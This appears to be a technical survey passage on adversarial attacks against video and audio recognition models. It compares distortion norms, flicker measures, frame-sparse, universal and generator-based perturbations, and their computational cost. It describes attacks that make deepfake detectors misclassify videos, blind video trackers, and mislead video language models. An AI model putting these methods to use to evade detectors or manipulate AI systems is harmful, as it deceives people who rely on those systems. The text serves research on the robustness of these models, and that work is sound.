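Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 videos with a mean change of 2 levels, and fails on the other 20 with a mean change of 6, where the maximum allowed is 10. The reported distortion is 2.0 if the paper counts only successes, 2.8 if it counts the actual change to every video, and 3.6 if it counts each failure as 10. Counting only successes makes an attack that works on easy videos and fails on hard ones look better than it is. Counting failures at the maximum avoids that, but the result then depends on the limit the researchers chose. A reader can't convert one figure into another without knowing the success rate and the distortion of the failures.

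### Frame order and flicker

Even two papers that report the same norm in the same way can describe videos that look very different. L∞, L2 and L0 don't depend on the order of the frames or on whether a pixel gets lighter or darker. Suppose one attacker brightens a grey wall by eight levels in every frame of a video. Another alternates between brightening it by eight levels and darkening it by eight from one frame to the next. All three norms are the same for both perturbations, but the wall is only slightly lighter in the first video, while in the second it jumps by 16 levels between consecutive frames.

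Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, built an attack entirely out of such changes. It adds one colour offset to every pixel of a frame and a different offset to the next frame, so a 90-frame clip has only 270 numbers to optimise (three colours for each frame). Any single frame just looks a little tinted. The researchers measured the perturbation in two ways, where T is the number of frames and δₜ,c is the offset of colour c in frame t:

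- thickness = the sum of |δₜ,c| over all frames and colours, divided by 3T
- roughness = the sum of |δₜ,c − δₜ₋₁,c|, divided by 3T

Thickness and roughness are both percentages of the full pixel range, so 1 per cent is about 2.6 grey levels. On the grey wall, both perturbations have a thickness of 3.1 per cent, but roughness is 0 for the steady one and 6.3 per cent for the alternating one.

The attack minimises a misclassification loss plus penalties on how large the offsets are and how abruptly they change. Offsets computed separately for each clip fooled I3D, a standard action-recognition network, every time, with an average thickness of 1.0 per cent and a roughness of 0.83 per cent. A single pattern meant to work on any clip fooled I3D on 93 per cent of clips, but its thickness was 15.5 per cent, or about 40 grey levels.

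Pony and colleagues also showed that there is a trade-off between thickness and roughness. They attacked a clip of a juggler, chosen because it was hard to attack, using only one of the two penalties at a time, and did the same in a second example.

| Clip | Penalty on | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juggler | Size | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Juggler | Abrupt change | 7.45% | 2.20% |
| Second example | Size | 0.87% | 1.24% |
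| Second example | Abrupt change | 1.66% | 0.60% |

In the juggling clip, Pony and colleagues found the smoother perturbation less noticeable, although its average offset was two and a half times as large. If they are right, anyone choosing the smaller average change would have picked the more visible perturbation. But this is their own judgement of one clip, and they didn't test it on viewers. In the preprint they call the flicker practically unnoticeable, while in the conference version they say only that it may go unnoticed in some cases. They also played patterns designed to work on any clip through a coloured light bulb in a real room, and they accept that these patterns are visible.

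The order of the offsets also affects how often they fool the network. With offsets of up to 20 per cent of the pixel range, the pattern designed to work on any clip fooled I3D 93.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the same offsets among frames and colours, which leaves all three norms unchanged, the rate fell to 42.0 per cent on average.

In the run that Pony and colleagues describe in detail, most of the computation went into making the flicker faint. A wrong label became the top prediction at iteration 40, and the attack then reduced the flicker's thickness and roughness until it converged at around iteration 600. An attacker who only needed a misclassification could have stopped after about a fifteenth of the work. Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks on images differ in a similar way.

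### Measuring flicker

Some papers now score temporal smoothness separately. *FeatureFool* (2025) uses a temporal-inconsistency index, which shifts one frame along the video's motion and measures how far it differs from its neighbour. Ordinary movement should mostly cancel out, leaving the flicker. When the attack strength on one network was raised from 0.1 to 0.4, the success rate rose from 29 to 70 per cent. SSIM, which compares the videos frame by frame, fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, but the inconsistency index nearly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.8. On a second network, the index rose by just 14 per cent, so the two measures don't always diverge. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) reports motion smoothness and temporal flickering alongside pixel error.

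Tests with viewers are less common. In *LocalStyleFool* (2024), people rated 40 videos from 1 to 5 for consistency. The rating covered both smoothness within a frame and smooth transitions between frames, so it can't isolate flicker.

More direct evidence comes from tools that protect artists by adding small perturbations to a picture, so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. In *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery*, Passananti, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied three of these tools to videos one frame at a time. The perturbations were hard to detect on a still frame but caused noticeable flicker in playback. The tools contain random steps, so even nearly identical frames get different perturbations. The researchers then made the perturbations in a scene build on one another and ran two user studies with 525 participants in all. Participants found the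 result more visually appealing than frame-by-frame protection by one of the tools, and the researchers attribute this to reduced flicker.

Frame-by-frame protection was also slow. Each frame took up to a minute and a half, so one minute of video at 30 frames a second could take up to 45 hours.

### Averaging the perturbation away

A perturbation that changes at random between frames has another weakness, because anyone can remove much of it by averaging the frames. If k frames show the same scene and carry independent perturbations of equal strength, averaging them preserves the scene but shrinks the typical perturbation to 1/√k of its size, or about 45 per cent for five frames. Averaging does not weaken a perturbation that stays the same from frame to frame. Passananti and colleagues used averaging and related methods on protected videos, and style-copying models trained on the recovered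 frames were about as good as those trained on unprotected video.

In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (July 2026) wanted to stop video-generating models from imitating a person whose videos are online. They aimed their perturbations at the encoder, the part of the generator that compresses frames into a code, and measured how far they moved that code. They then applied seven operations to the video, including averaging adjacent frames, replacing each frame with the mean of its two neighbours, and dropping frames and filling the gaps. When they had optimised each frame's perturbation independently, each of the seven operations removed almost all of its effect on the code.

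Averaging two frames with independent perturbations only halves the perturbation's squared size, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain such a complete loss. The averaged perturbation presumably no longer pushes the encoder in a useful direction.

Frame-by-frame protection worked poorly even on unfiltered video. It made the encoder's reconstruction of a single image nearly black, but when it was applied to each frame of a video, it disrupted the first frames and the picture gradually recovered in later ones. The researchers conclude that perturbations designed for separate images weaken because the encoder combines each frame with earlier ones. In one test, they trained a generator on protected videos and used a face-recognition model to compare the people it generated with the real ones. The similarity score was 0.623 without protection and between 0.431 and 0.585 with three image-protection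 tools applied frame by frame.

Optimising all the frames of a video together worked much better, but only when the result was not filtered. The table gives similarity scores for two perturbations in the same test, where lower scores mean better protection. The researchers computed the first with PGD over each whole video, without restricting how it varied over time. The second comes from their own method, which builds each frame of the perturbation by adding a small adjustment to the average of the earlier ones.

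| Treatment of the protected video | Whole-video PGD | Temporally consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Five-frame average | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian filter over time | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass filter over time | 0.503 | 0.097 |

Filtering brought the PGD scores back to between 74 and 81 per cent of the unprotected level. Huang and colleagues say filtering fully erased the protection, which slightly overstates the result. The consistent perturbation was weaker before filtering, but filtering didn't reduce its effect. An attacker who expects filtering therefore has to accept a weaker attack, a trade-off that an L∞ budget doesn't reflect.

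Perturbations with the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. Every method in the study had an L∞ limit of 0.1, about 25 grey levels, well above the eight or so at which viewers begin to notice changes in still images. Huang and colleagues scored visibility with VMAF, a measure from Netflix that predicts how viewers would rate a video and takes motion into account. On one dataset, clean videos scored 99.2, random noise at the same limit 92.7, the consistent perturbation 82.8, and the three image tools 80.9, 74.6 and 52.5. The researchers call their perturbation imperceptible, but it scored about ten points below random noise, and they showed none of the videos to viewers.

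### Speech as a long input

Sound recordings raise the same questions as video. At 16,000 samples a second, ten seconds of speech has 160,000 values, slightly more than a 224 × 224 colour frame. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that turns speech into text, and tried to make it write a sentence of their choice. They followed the convention for images and measured the largest change to any sample, but expressed it in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording:

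distortion = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|).

Carlini and Wagner measure distortion in decibels by comparing the largest change to a recording with its loudest sample. This is a relative L∞ distortion, so it doesn't grow with the length of the recording. At −20 decibels, the largest change is a tenth of the loudest sample, and at −31, the average in their first experiment, it is about 1/35. They compare 31 decibels to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

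Because the scale depends on one sample, the peak, a single loud noise can skew it. If a door slams during a quiet conversation and its peak is ten times that of the speech, the same perturbation scores 20 decibels lower, even though a listener would hear it just as well during the speech.

As with images, minimising the peak directly made the optimisation oscillate. Carlini and Wagner therefore put a gradually falling cap on the peak (an L∞ limit) and minimised the squared L2 distortion plus a misclassification loss under it. The attack optimised the whole recording at once, for up to 5,000 iterations, and produced the exact target sentence for all ten targets on each of 100 recordings.

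Attacking one recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten were processed together. Using the L∞ measure clearly hadn't made the attack fast. FGSM could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase but couldn't make it produce a chosen one. The loss fell quickly at first but levelled off well before the target sentence appeared. As with ImageNet labels, whether one step was enough depended on the attacker's goal.

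Changing the goal also changed the distortion and the number of steps:

| Task | Average distortion | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence | −31 dB | Up to 5,000 |
| Music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 20,000 |
| Speech to silence | Below −45 dB | Not given |

A loss designed to stop optimizing letters that were already correct lowered the first figure to −38 decibels, but the resulting perturbation was guaranteed to work only with DeepSpeech's simpler method of choosing letters. Making a perturbation survive MP3 compression raised its distortion by about 15 decibels, making its peak more than five times as high.

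Later researchers replaced the peak with models of hearing, which capture effects that the largest sample doesn't. *Dompteur* (2021) explains that people can't hear a tone below a certain loudness, which depends on the tone's frequency. A loud tone can also hide quieter ones at other frequencies, and a sound can hide another of the same frequency that comes close to it in time. A perturbation can therefore be fairly large where the recording hides it, while a much smaller one in a silent passage may be audible.

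*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) confined its perturbations to the parts of a recording where people can hardly hear them. Listeners in its tests recognised the original words but never the hidden ones. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used sounds in the recording to mask its perturbations and still produced the full target sentence every time. Participants in its listening study couldn't hear the changes. A separate, more robust set of perturbations survived simulated room echoes but not real playback through a loudspeaker.

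Most of these attacks first found a working perturbation and then refined it to be quieter or more robust. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, included the hearing model from the start. Their version did better with listeners and had a better signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation. This ratio is a relative form of L2, and it stays about the same as a recording gets longer because both energies grow together. However, the word error rate was higher, so the quieter perturbations produced the attacker's intended sentence less reliably.

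## Methods that lower the cost per frame

A 20-step attack on every frame of a one-minute video at 30 frames per second takes 36,000 gradient evaluations, whichever norm limits the perturbation. Attackers can reduce that total by changing only some of the frames, adding the same perturbation to every frame, or training a neural network to compute each frame's perturbation in a single forward pass. These methods usually make the perturbation more visible or lower the success rate on new videos.

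### A norm that leaves whole frames untouched

An L0 limit keeps the number of changed pixels low, but those pixels can be scattered over every frame. An attacker who wants to change few frames can use the L2,1 norm instead, which adds up the L2 distortions of the separate frames:

L2,1(δ) = ‖δ₁‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂

Here δₜ is the whole perturbation of frame t, and T is the number of frames.

Suppose a perturbation of a two-frame video has an L2 distortion of 3 in one frame and 4 in the other. Its L2 distortion over the whole video is 5, and its L2,1 distortion is 7. A second perturbation, with a distortion of 5 in one frame and none in the other, has an L2 and an L2,1 distortion of 5. The two perturbations are therefore equal under L2, but the one concentrated in a single frame is smaller under L2,1.

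An L2,1 penalty can also reduce a frame's perturbation to exactly zero. Shortening one frame's perturbation by a small amount h lowers the L2,1 total by h, however short that perturbation already is. The same change lowers the L2 total by only about h·‖δₜ‖₂/‖δ‖₂, which is almost nothing once the frame's perturbation is small. An L2 penalty therefore has little effect on faint perturbations, and they remain in every frame.

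An attacker using the L2,1 norm minimises

λ·L2,1(δ) − J(x + δ, y),

where the constant λ sets how heavily distortion counts. Changing a clean frame is worthwhile only if the loss rises by more than λ per unit of distortion, which means that the gradient for that frame must be longer than λ. If λ is 0.5 and the gradients for three frames have lengths 2, 0.8 and 0.3, the attacker changes the first two frames and leaves the third alone. With an L2 penalty and a roughly linear loss, the third frame would still get a perturbation, 15 per cent as long as the first frame's. Within a changed frame, L2,1 behaves like ordinary L2, so it doesn't favour changing few pixels.

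### Perturbations that carry forward

In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, the researchers used this penalty against networks that recognise actions in 40-frame videos. These networks extract features from each frame and pass them in order to a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier frames. A perturbation in one frame can therefore affect how the network labels later ones. To find out how few frames were enough, the researchers forced all but the first few to stay clean:

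| Frames changed, out of 40 | Success | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The average change is probably measured in grey levels and only over the changed frames. If so, the one-frame attack changed its frame 28 times as much as the 40-frame attack changed each of its own, yet failed on two videos in five. The eight-frame attack always succeeded, but its total distortion was also larger than the 40-frame attack's (8 × 0.61 = 4.9, compared with 40 × 0.07 = 2.8).

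The effect also fades. In one example with eight changed frames, the network returned to the correct label for the last four frames. At 30 frames a second, forty frames last little more than a second, so an attacker would probably have to renew the perturbation many times in a long video.

Recurrent memory helps the attack but isn't essential. When the researchers changed the first 20 frames, the attack succeeded on every video against two kinds of recurrent network with long memories, and on 95.2 per cent of videos against a simpler kind of recurrent network. It succeeded on 87.3 per cent against a network that only averages over the frames.

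The L2,1 norm doesn't save computation by itself, because the attacker still needs gradients for every frame to choose which ones to leave clean. The researchers reduced computation by shortening the video. They attacked only the first 20 frames, as if these were the whole video, then put them back in front of the remaining clean frames. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames, 1.37 for 20, 0.35 for 5 and 0.09 for 1, so the time was roughly proportional to the number of frames.

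For these shortened videos, the researchers went back to ordinary L2. L2,1 would have left some of the 20 frames clean, which would have weakened the effect on the frames that followed.

### Attacking only the first frame of a tracking task

Some newer video models, such as SAM 2, depend even more on their first frame. After a user marks an object in that frame, SAM 2 stores the frame's features and compares later frames with them to outline the object through the video. A mistake in the first frame can therefore make the outlines wrong in all later frames.

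In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on SAM 2. One changed only the first frame, and the other added a single perturbation, optimised for each video, to every frame. Both took ten gradient-sign steps under an L∞ limit. The table shows the average score out of 100 on 100 videos of 100 frames each. The score combines how well the predicted outline overlaps the object with how accurately it follows the edge.

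| Frames changed | L∞ limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.2 |
| All, with one shared perturbation | 4/255 | 62.0 |
| All, with one shared perturbation | 8/255 | 51.0 |
| First only | 4/255 | 19.6 |
| First only | 8/255 | 18.7 |

Perturbing only the first frame, even with half the budget, did far more damage than perturbing all 100. One likely reason is that a shared perturbation has to work on 100 different frames, while a first-frame perturbation can be tailored to the most important one. The shared perturbation also alters the stored features and the later frames in similar ways, so they may still match.

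The first-frame attack also needs much less computation. Ten steps over 100 frames take about 1,000 per-frame gradient evaluations, while ten steps on the first frame take ten. Both attacks additionally run the model on the clean video for comparison. The first-frame scores in the table come from a version that looks ahead to later frames without computing gradients for them. Without looking ahead, the attack still lowered the score to 22.0 at the 4/255 limit.

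This shortcut only works if the model relies on a reference frame and the attacker controls that frame. It does not work on a deepfake detector that judges every frame separately.

### Finding key frames by querying the model

A black-box attacker can't compute which frames have the largest gradients and has to query the model to find out. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured whether finding these frames is worth the queries. Their attack receives only the model's top label and its probability.

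The attack starts from a second video that belongs to another class. Changing the original video step by step into the second one must produce a wrong label at some point, and the attack finds that point by trying different distances in that direction. It then tests small random changes to the direction to find one that produces a wrong label at a shorter distance.

To choose the key frames, the attack leaves one frame clean at a time and measures the model's confidence in the wrong label. The higher the confidence, the more dispensable the frame. The attack then drops frames from the set it perturbs, starting with the most dispensable, as long as the label stays wrong and the average change in the remaining frames stays within a limit. A further version also confines the perturbation to the salient parts of each frame, usually the foreground.

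Wei and colleagues tested C3D, which processes space and time together, and LRCN, which is recurrent, on two collections of action videos. Both networks read 16 frames from each video. Every attack eventually succeeded, and the table gives the median number of queries per video when any wrong label counted as success.

| Network and videos | All frames | Key frames | Key frames, salient parts only |
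|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,510 | 13,537 | 10,616 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,655 | 15,370 | 13,312 |

Choosing key frames reduced the number of queries by 7 to 18 per cent in three cases but increased it by 19 per cent in the fourth. The paper's main figure, a reduction of more than 28 per cent, depends on also restricting the attack to salient parts, and even then the reduction for C3D on HMDB-51 is slightly smaller, at 27 per cent.

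Attacking only key frames reduces the number of queries only slightly, partly because the attack still changed 12 or 13 of the 16 frames. In a preliminary test on 30 videos, Wei and colleagues removed the limit on the average change, and the attack needed to alter only 2.6 frames per video. Compared with the strictest limit, however, it used just 11 per cent fewer queries and changed those frames about twice as much. Each query submits the whole clip, so leaving frames clean helps only by giving the attacker fewer values to adjust.

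The search for key frames also uses queries, about 12 per cent of the total in these tests. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the search used about 40 per cent of the queries, and the median number of queries on UCF-101 rose from 207,945 to 313,229 for C3D and from 445,279 to 566,719 for LRCN.

### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation moves nearly all the computation into a single optimisation. The attacker collects N training frames and looks for one δ that works on as many of them as possible:

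maximise (1/N) · [J(x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + J(x_N + δ, y_N)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here xᵢ is a whole frame and yᵢ is its correct label. Applying the resulting perturbation to a new frame takes one addition per pixel value, plus clipping to the valid range. This step needs no gradients or access to the model, so it is fast enough for live video. The method works under any norm.

A universal perturbation usually has to be larger than one made for a single frame, because the gradients of different frames partly cancel. For example, two frames of four pixels might have gradients (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1). With an L∞ limit of 0.1, a separate sign step for each frame has a predicted gain of 0.07. The average gradient is (0.35, 0, 0, 0.05), so the best shared step has a predicted gain of only 0.04 per frame. A shared step would need a limit of 0.175 to reach 0.07.

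Universal perturbations can work well on videos that the attacker didn't use to make them. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, one universal perturbation fooled an action-recognition network on all the training videos and 95.2 per cent of the test videos.

**Deepfake detectors.** *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* presents universal perturbations for four detectors from the three best entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge. The researchers optimised each perturbation on 100 videos and tested it on others, adding it to the face in every frame. They set an L∞ limit of 40/255 and mildly penalised L2 distortion. They made one set to pass fakes off as real and another to pass real videos off as fake.

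Each perturbation fooled the detector it was made for on every test video. Success rates on the other detectors ranged from 20 to 94.5 per cent. The perturbation made for NTech Lab's detector transferred best, with a success rate of at least 75 per cent on each of the others.

Against the same detectors, a white-box attack on each frame separately also succeeded on every video, with an average L∞ distortion of only 0.0077, or about two grey levels, compared with 40 for the universal perturbations. The researchers found the 40-level perturbations easier to see than the per-frame ones. Alert viewers begin to notice changes in photographs at around eight levels, although the researchers describe universal perturbations as fairly imperceptible at limits below 0.1, or about 25 levels.

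The universal perturbation was larger but didn't clearly transfer better than perturbations computed for each frame. When the researchers attacked each frame of the NTech Lab detector's input with a method designed for transfer, the average distortion was 0.018, or between four and five levels. The resulting videos fooled the other three detectors 72 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 94.5 per cent for the universal perturbation. The main advantage of the universal perturbation is that someone with no technical knowledge can add it to any video.

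A shared perturbation can also have a simpler structure. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) describes an attack meant to make Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, miss everything in footage from fixed cameras. The attack penalises the perturbation's nuclear norm, a measure of how complicated its pattern is.

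Treat one colour channel of the perturbation as a table of numbers with as many rows and columns as the image. Any such table is a sum of simple layers, each of which multiplies a single column of numbers by a single row. A number called a singular value, σ, gives the strength of each layer, and the nuclear norm adds these up:

‖δ‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ

The L2 distortion of the channel is √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), so the nuclear norm pushes whole layers to zero much as L2,1 pushes whole frames to zero. A single layer on a 768 × 576 image is set by 1,344 numbers (768 + 576), compared with 442,368 for an unrestricted channel. The researchers wanted patterns with few layers because an L1 penalty, which favours sparse changes, had produced flickering noise that trailed behind moving objects.

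The attack removed about 94 per cent of the detected boxes in one set of surveillance clips and 81 per cent in footage of a street crossing. A version restricted to the strongest layer removed 55 and 58 per cent respectively, but it also ran for 50 steps instead of 100, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

Jacob and colleagues optimised each perturbation on the same clip they tested it on. As they describe the method, every step averages the gradient over all the frames, so 100 steps on an average surveillance clip of 795 frames would take 79,500 gradient evaluations, as many as 100 steps on each frame separately. A shared perturbation saves computation only when the attacker adds it to frames that weren't used to optimise it, and their results don't show how well it would work on those frames. They also call the method more efficient than earlier nuclear-norm attacks,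 but give no running times.

Gebremedhin and colleagues optimised perturbations on roughly the first 100 frames of ten videos, then tested them unchanged on later frames, up to frame 1,000. This spreads roughly 1,000 gradient evaluations over 1,000 frames, or one per frame instead of ten. The tracker's average overlap with the object rose by 28.7 per cent, so the perturbations lost some of their effect but still worked. With an earlier method, the overlap rose by 46.1 per cent.

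### A universal attack on video segmentation

The strongest recent results come from attacks designed around how the target model uses memory. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) attacked SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, with a perturbation that works on any video and starts working almost immediately.

Earlier attacks mostly tried to erase the predicted outline in each frame. But SAM 3 stores its underlying estimates as well as the final outline, and these can still contain traces of the object after the outline has disappeared, so the model may find it again later. Shen and colleagues therefore attacked the stored features directly, in two phases:

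1. They optimised the perturbation on first frames only, pushing the stored features towards those of an image with no marked object.
2. They continued on longer sequences and also evened out the features that the model uses to locate the object in later frames.

Both phases adjust the same perturbation. Training ran on one graphics card and made ten passes through a public video collection, with eight frames from each video, so it used at most 80 frame evaluations per training video.

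The table gives scores for tests in which the user outlines the object, on two sets of validation videos that weren't used in training. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| L∞ limit | DAVIS 2017 | YouTube-VOS 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| 4/255 | 55.6 | 41.0 |
| 6/255 | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| 8/255 | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| 10/255 | 8.4 | 14.0 |

The best earlier universal attack, retrained in the same way, lowered the score on DAVIS only to 55.4 with a limit of 10/255. Shen and colleagues got practically the same score with a limit of 4/255, so a better objective made up for a limit six grey levels smaller. A larger limit didn't always make the attack stronger, though. On MOSEv2, a collection of harder videos, the score was lower at 4/255 (21.0) than at 10/255 (24.6).

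These limits are far below the 40 levels of the universal deepfake attack. The two results aren't directly comparable, because making a tracker lose an object is a different task from making a detector choose a particular label. But the lower limits show that a universal perturbation doesn't have to be obvious.

Shen and colleagues also tested the perturbation on different sets of frames. Adding it only to the first frame reduced the DAVIS score to 23.3, adding it only to the later frames reduced it to 9.6, and adding it to every frame reduced it to 8.4. Gebremedhin and colleagues, by contrast, had found that changing only the first frame did more damage than changing every frame. The models differ, and Shen and colleagues trained their perturbation for both the first frame and the later ones, which probably explains why adding it to every frame did the most damage in their tests.

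Optimising the perturbation on first frames alone and adding it to the whole video gave a score of 26.2, while optimising it on later frames alone gave 28.9. Both perturbations are much weaker than the one from the combined method, although all three take the same negligible amount of computation to apply.

The attack can also start partway through a video, so an attacker could join a live stream late. When the perturbation first appeared at frame 20, the score fell by at least half on 88 per cent of the remaining DAVIS frames that the model had tracked properly without an attack. But making the perturbation requires full access to the model, and the researchers optimised a new one for each model they attacked.

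### Training a network to produce perturbations

A generator is a network that takes in a frame and produces a perturbation for it. Unlike a universal perturbation, which is the same for every frame, this perturbation can adapt to the frame's content. To train the generator, an attacker adds its output to a training image, runs the result through a substitute model and uses the gradient to update the generator's weights. After training, each new frame needs one forward pass through the generator, with no optimisation loop and no access to the target model.

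In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a generator to attack video language models, which answer questions about videos. They argue that running PGD on videos with thousands of frames is impractical. This is true for anyone attacking a large collection, but the argument is less convincing when the attacker has one important video and a few hours to spare.

The generator's perturbations have an L∞ limit of 16/255. Its training objective has three terms. The first makes the correct answer less likely, and the second moves the substitute model's image features away from their original values. The third does the same to the features of a separate network trained to resist attack, which helps the perturbations transfer to other models.

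The researchers trained the generator in three stages. They first used captioned images for 1.4 million steps of 64 images each, or 89.6 million image evaluations, on eight A800 graphics cards. They then made 20 passes through a collection of questions and answers about images. Finally, they trained it on videos, putting frames from the same video in each batch so that it would learn to give similar frames similar perturbations. They didn't add an explicit penalty for flicker.

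The substitute was a small version of InternVL-2.5, an open model. The attack was tested on seven other models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which newer versions have since replaced. One of the seven was a larger relative of the substitute. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.8 per cent over the best earlier attacks on video questions. This figure compares attacks with one another, so it doesn't show how many more wrong answers the models gave.

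An attacker can sometimes avoid training any model, including a substitute for the target. *From Pretrain to Pain* attacks an openly published video encoder, the part of a model that turns frames into features. Many task-specific models reuse such encoders, so a perturbation that disrupts the shared features can disrupt those models too. The attacker doesn't have to know the task, but has to run a new optimisation for every video.

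### Which frames the model reads

A video language model usually reads only a small sample of the frames, because processing all of them would take too much computation. An attacker who knows which frames are sampled can perturb only those. If a model reads 30 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video, running 20 steps on each takes 600 gradient evaluations, compared with 36,000 for all 1,800 frames.

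Changing only 30 of the video's 1,800 frames also cuts its L0 distortion to a sixtieth and its L2 distortion to about an eighth, if the distortion in each changed frame stays the same. However, viewers might see the isolated changes as brief flashes.

The attacker often doesn't know which frames the model uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that some models sample evenly spaced frames, while others select frames based on scene changes or a learned measure of importance. An attacker who guesses the right spacing but starts one frame too late misses every sampled frame. Changing a tenth of the video's frames at random hits three of the 30 sampled frames on average, which is unlikely to be enough if the other 27 clearly show what is happening. Converting the video to a different frame rate can also change which frames are sampled.

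Changing every frame avoids this problem and takes little extra computation with a universal perturbation or a generator. Shen and colleagues found that their attack remained effective when they kept only every second frame, every third frame, or fewer, because each remaining frame was still perturbed.

For one of the slower attacks in their comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave all the frames within each second the same perturbation. A one-minute video then requires 60 perturbations instead of 1,800. At 20 steps each, that would take 1,200 gradient evaluations if each perturbation were optimised on a single frame. The model still gets a perturbed frame whichever one it reads, but a perturbation made for one frame may work less well on the others in that second if the scene moves quickly.

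### When sharing the computation pays off

Suppose that making a shared perturbation takes C gradient evaluations, and attacking one frame separately takes c. Attacking N frames separately takes N·c, so the shared perturbation needs less computation once

N > C/c.

A generator also needs some computation, a, for each new frame, so the condition becomes N > C/(c − a). The value of a is usually small because one forward pass takes less time than one gradient evaluation on a similar network.

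The universal attack in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* provides realistic numbers. It ran for 10,000 steps on eight frames at a time, which makes 80,000 gradient evaluations. It also averaged over altered copies of each frame to help the perturbation transfer between detectors. With nine copies, the number used in the paper's per-frame transfer attack, the total would be 720,000. The table shows how much video at 30 frames a second an attacker would have to process before sharing one perturbation across frames saved computation.

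| Steps per frame in the separate attack | C = 80,000 | C = 720,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 frames (22 minutes) | 360,000 frames (3 hours 20 minutes) |
| 20 | 4,000 frames (2 minutes 13 seconds) | 36,000 frames (20 minutes) |
| 100 | 800 frames (27 seconds) | 7,200 frames (4 minutes) |

The break-even point varies mostly with how soon the separate attack succeeds. If the attack fools a detector in one or two steps, even a feature-length film may be too short to justify a universal perturbation, but if a resistant model takes 100 steps per frame, half a minute of video can be long enough. If the separate attack also averaged over nine copies, each of its steps would take nine evaluations, and the break-even points in the last column would fall to those in the middle column.

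The calculation counts only computation. It treats a perturbation of 40 grey levels as equal to a perturbation of 2 grey levels because both fooled the detector. An attacker who needs the change to stay hidden may still prefer to attack each frame separately well past the break-even point.

For the generator of Zhang and colleagues, C is at least 89.6 million. Compared with running a 20-step attack on every frame against the same substitute model, the generator saves computation only after about 4.5 million frames, or 41 hours of video. If the target reads only 30 frames per video and the attacker knows which ones, the 20-step attack needs 600 evaluations per video, and the generator saves computation only after about 149,000 videos. However, Zhang and colleagues released the trained weights, so others can use the generator without training it.
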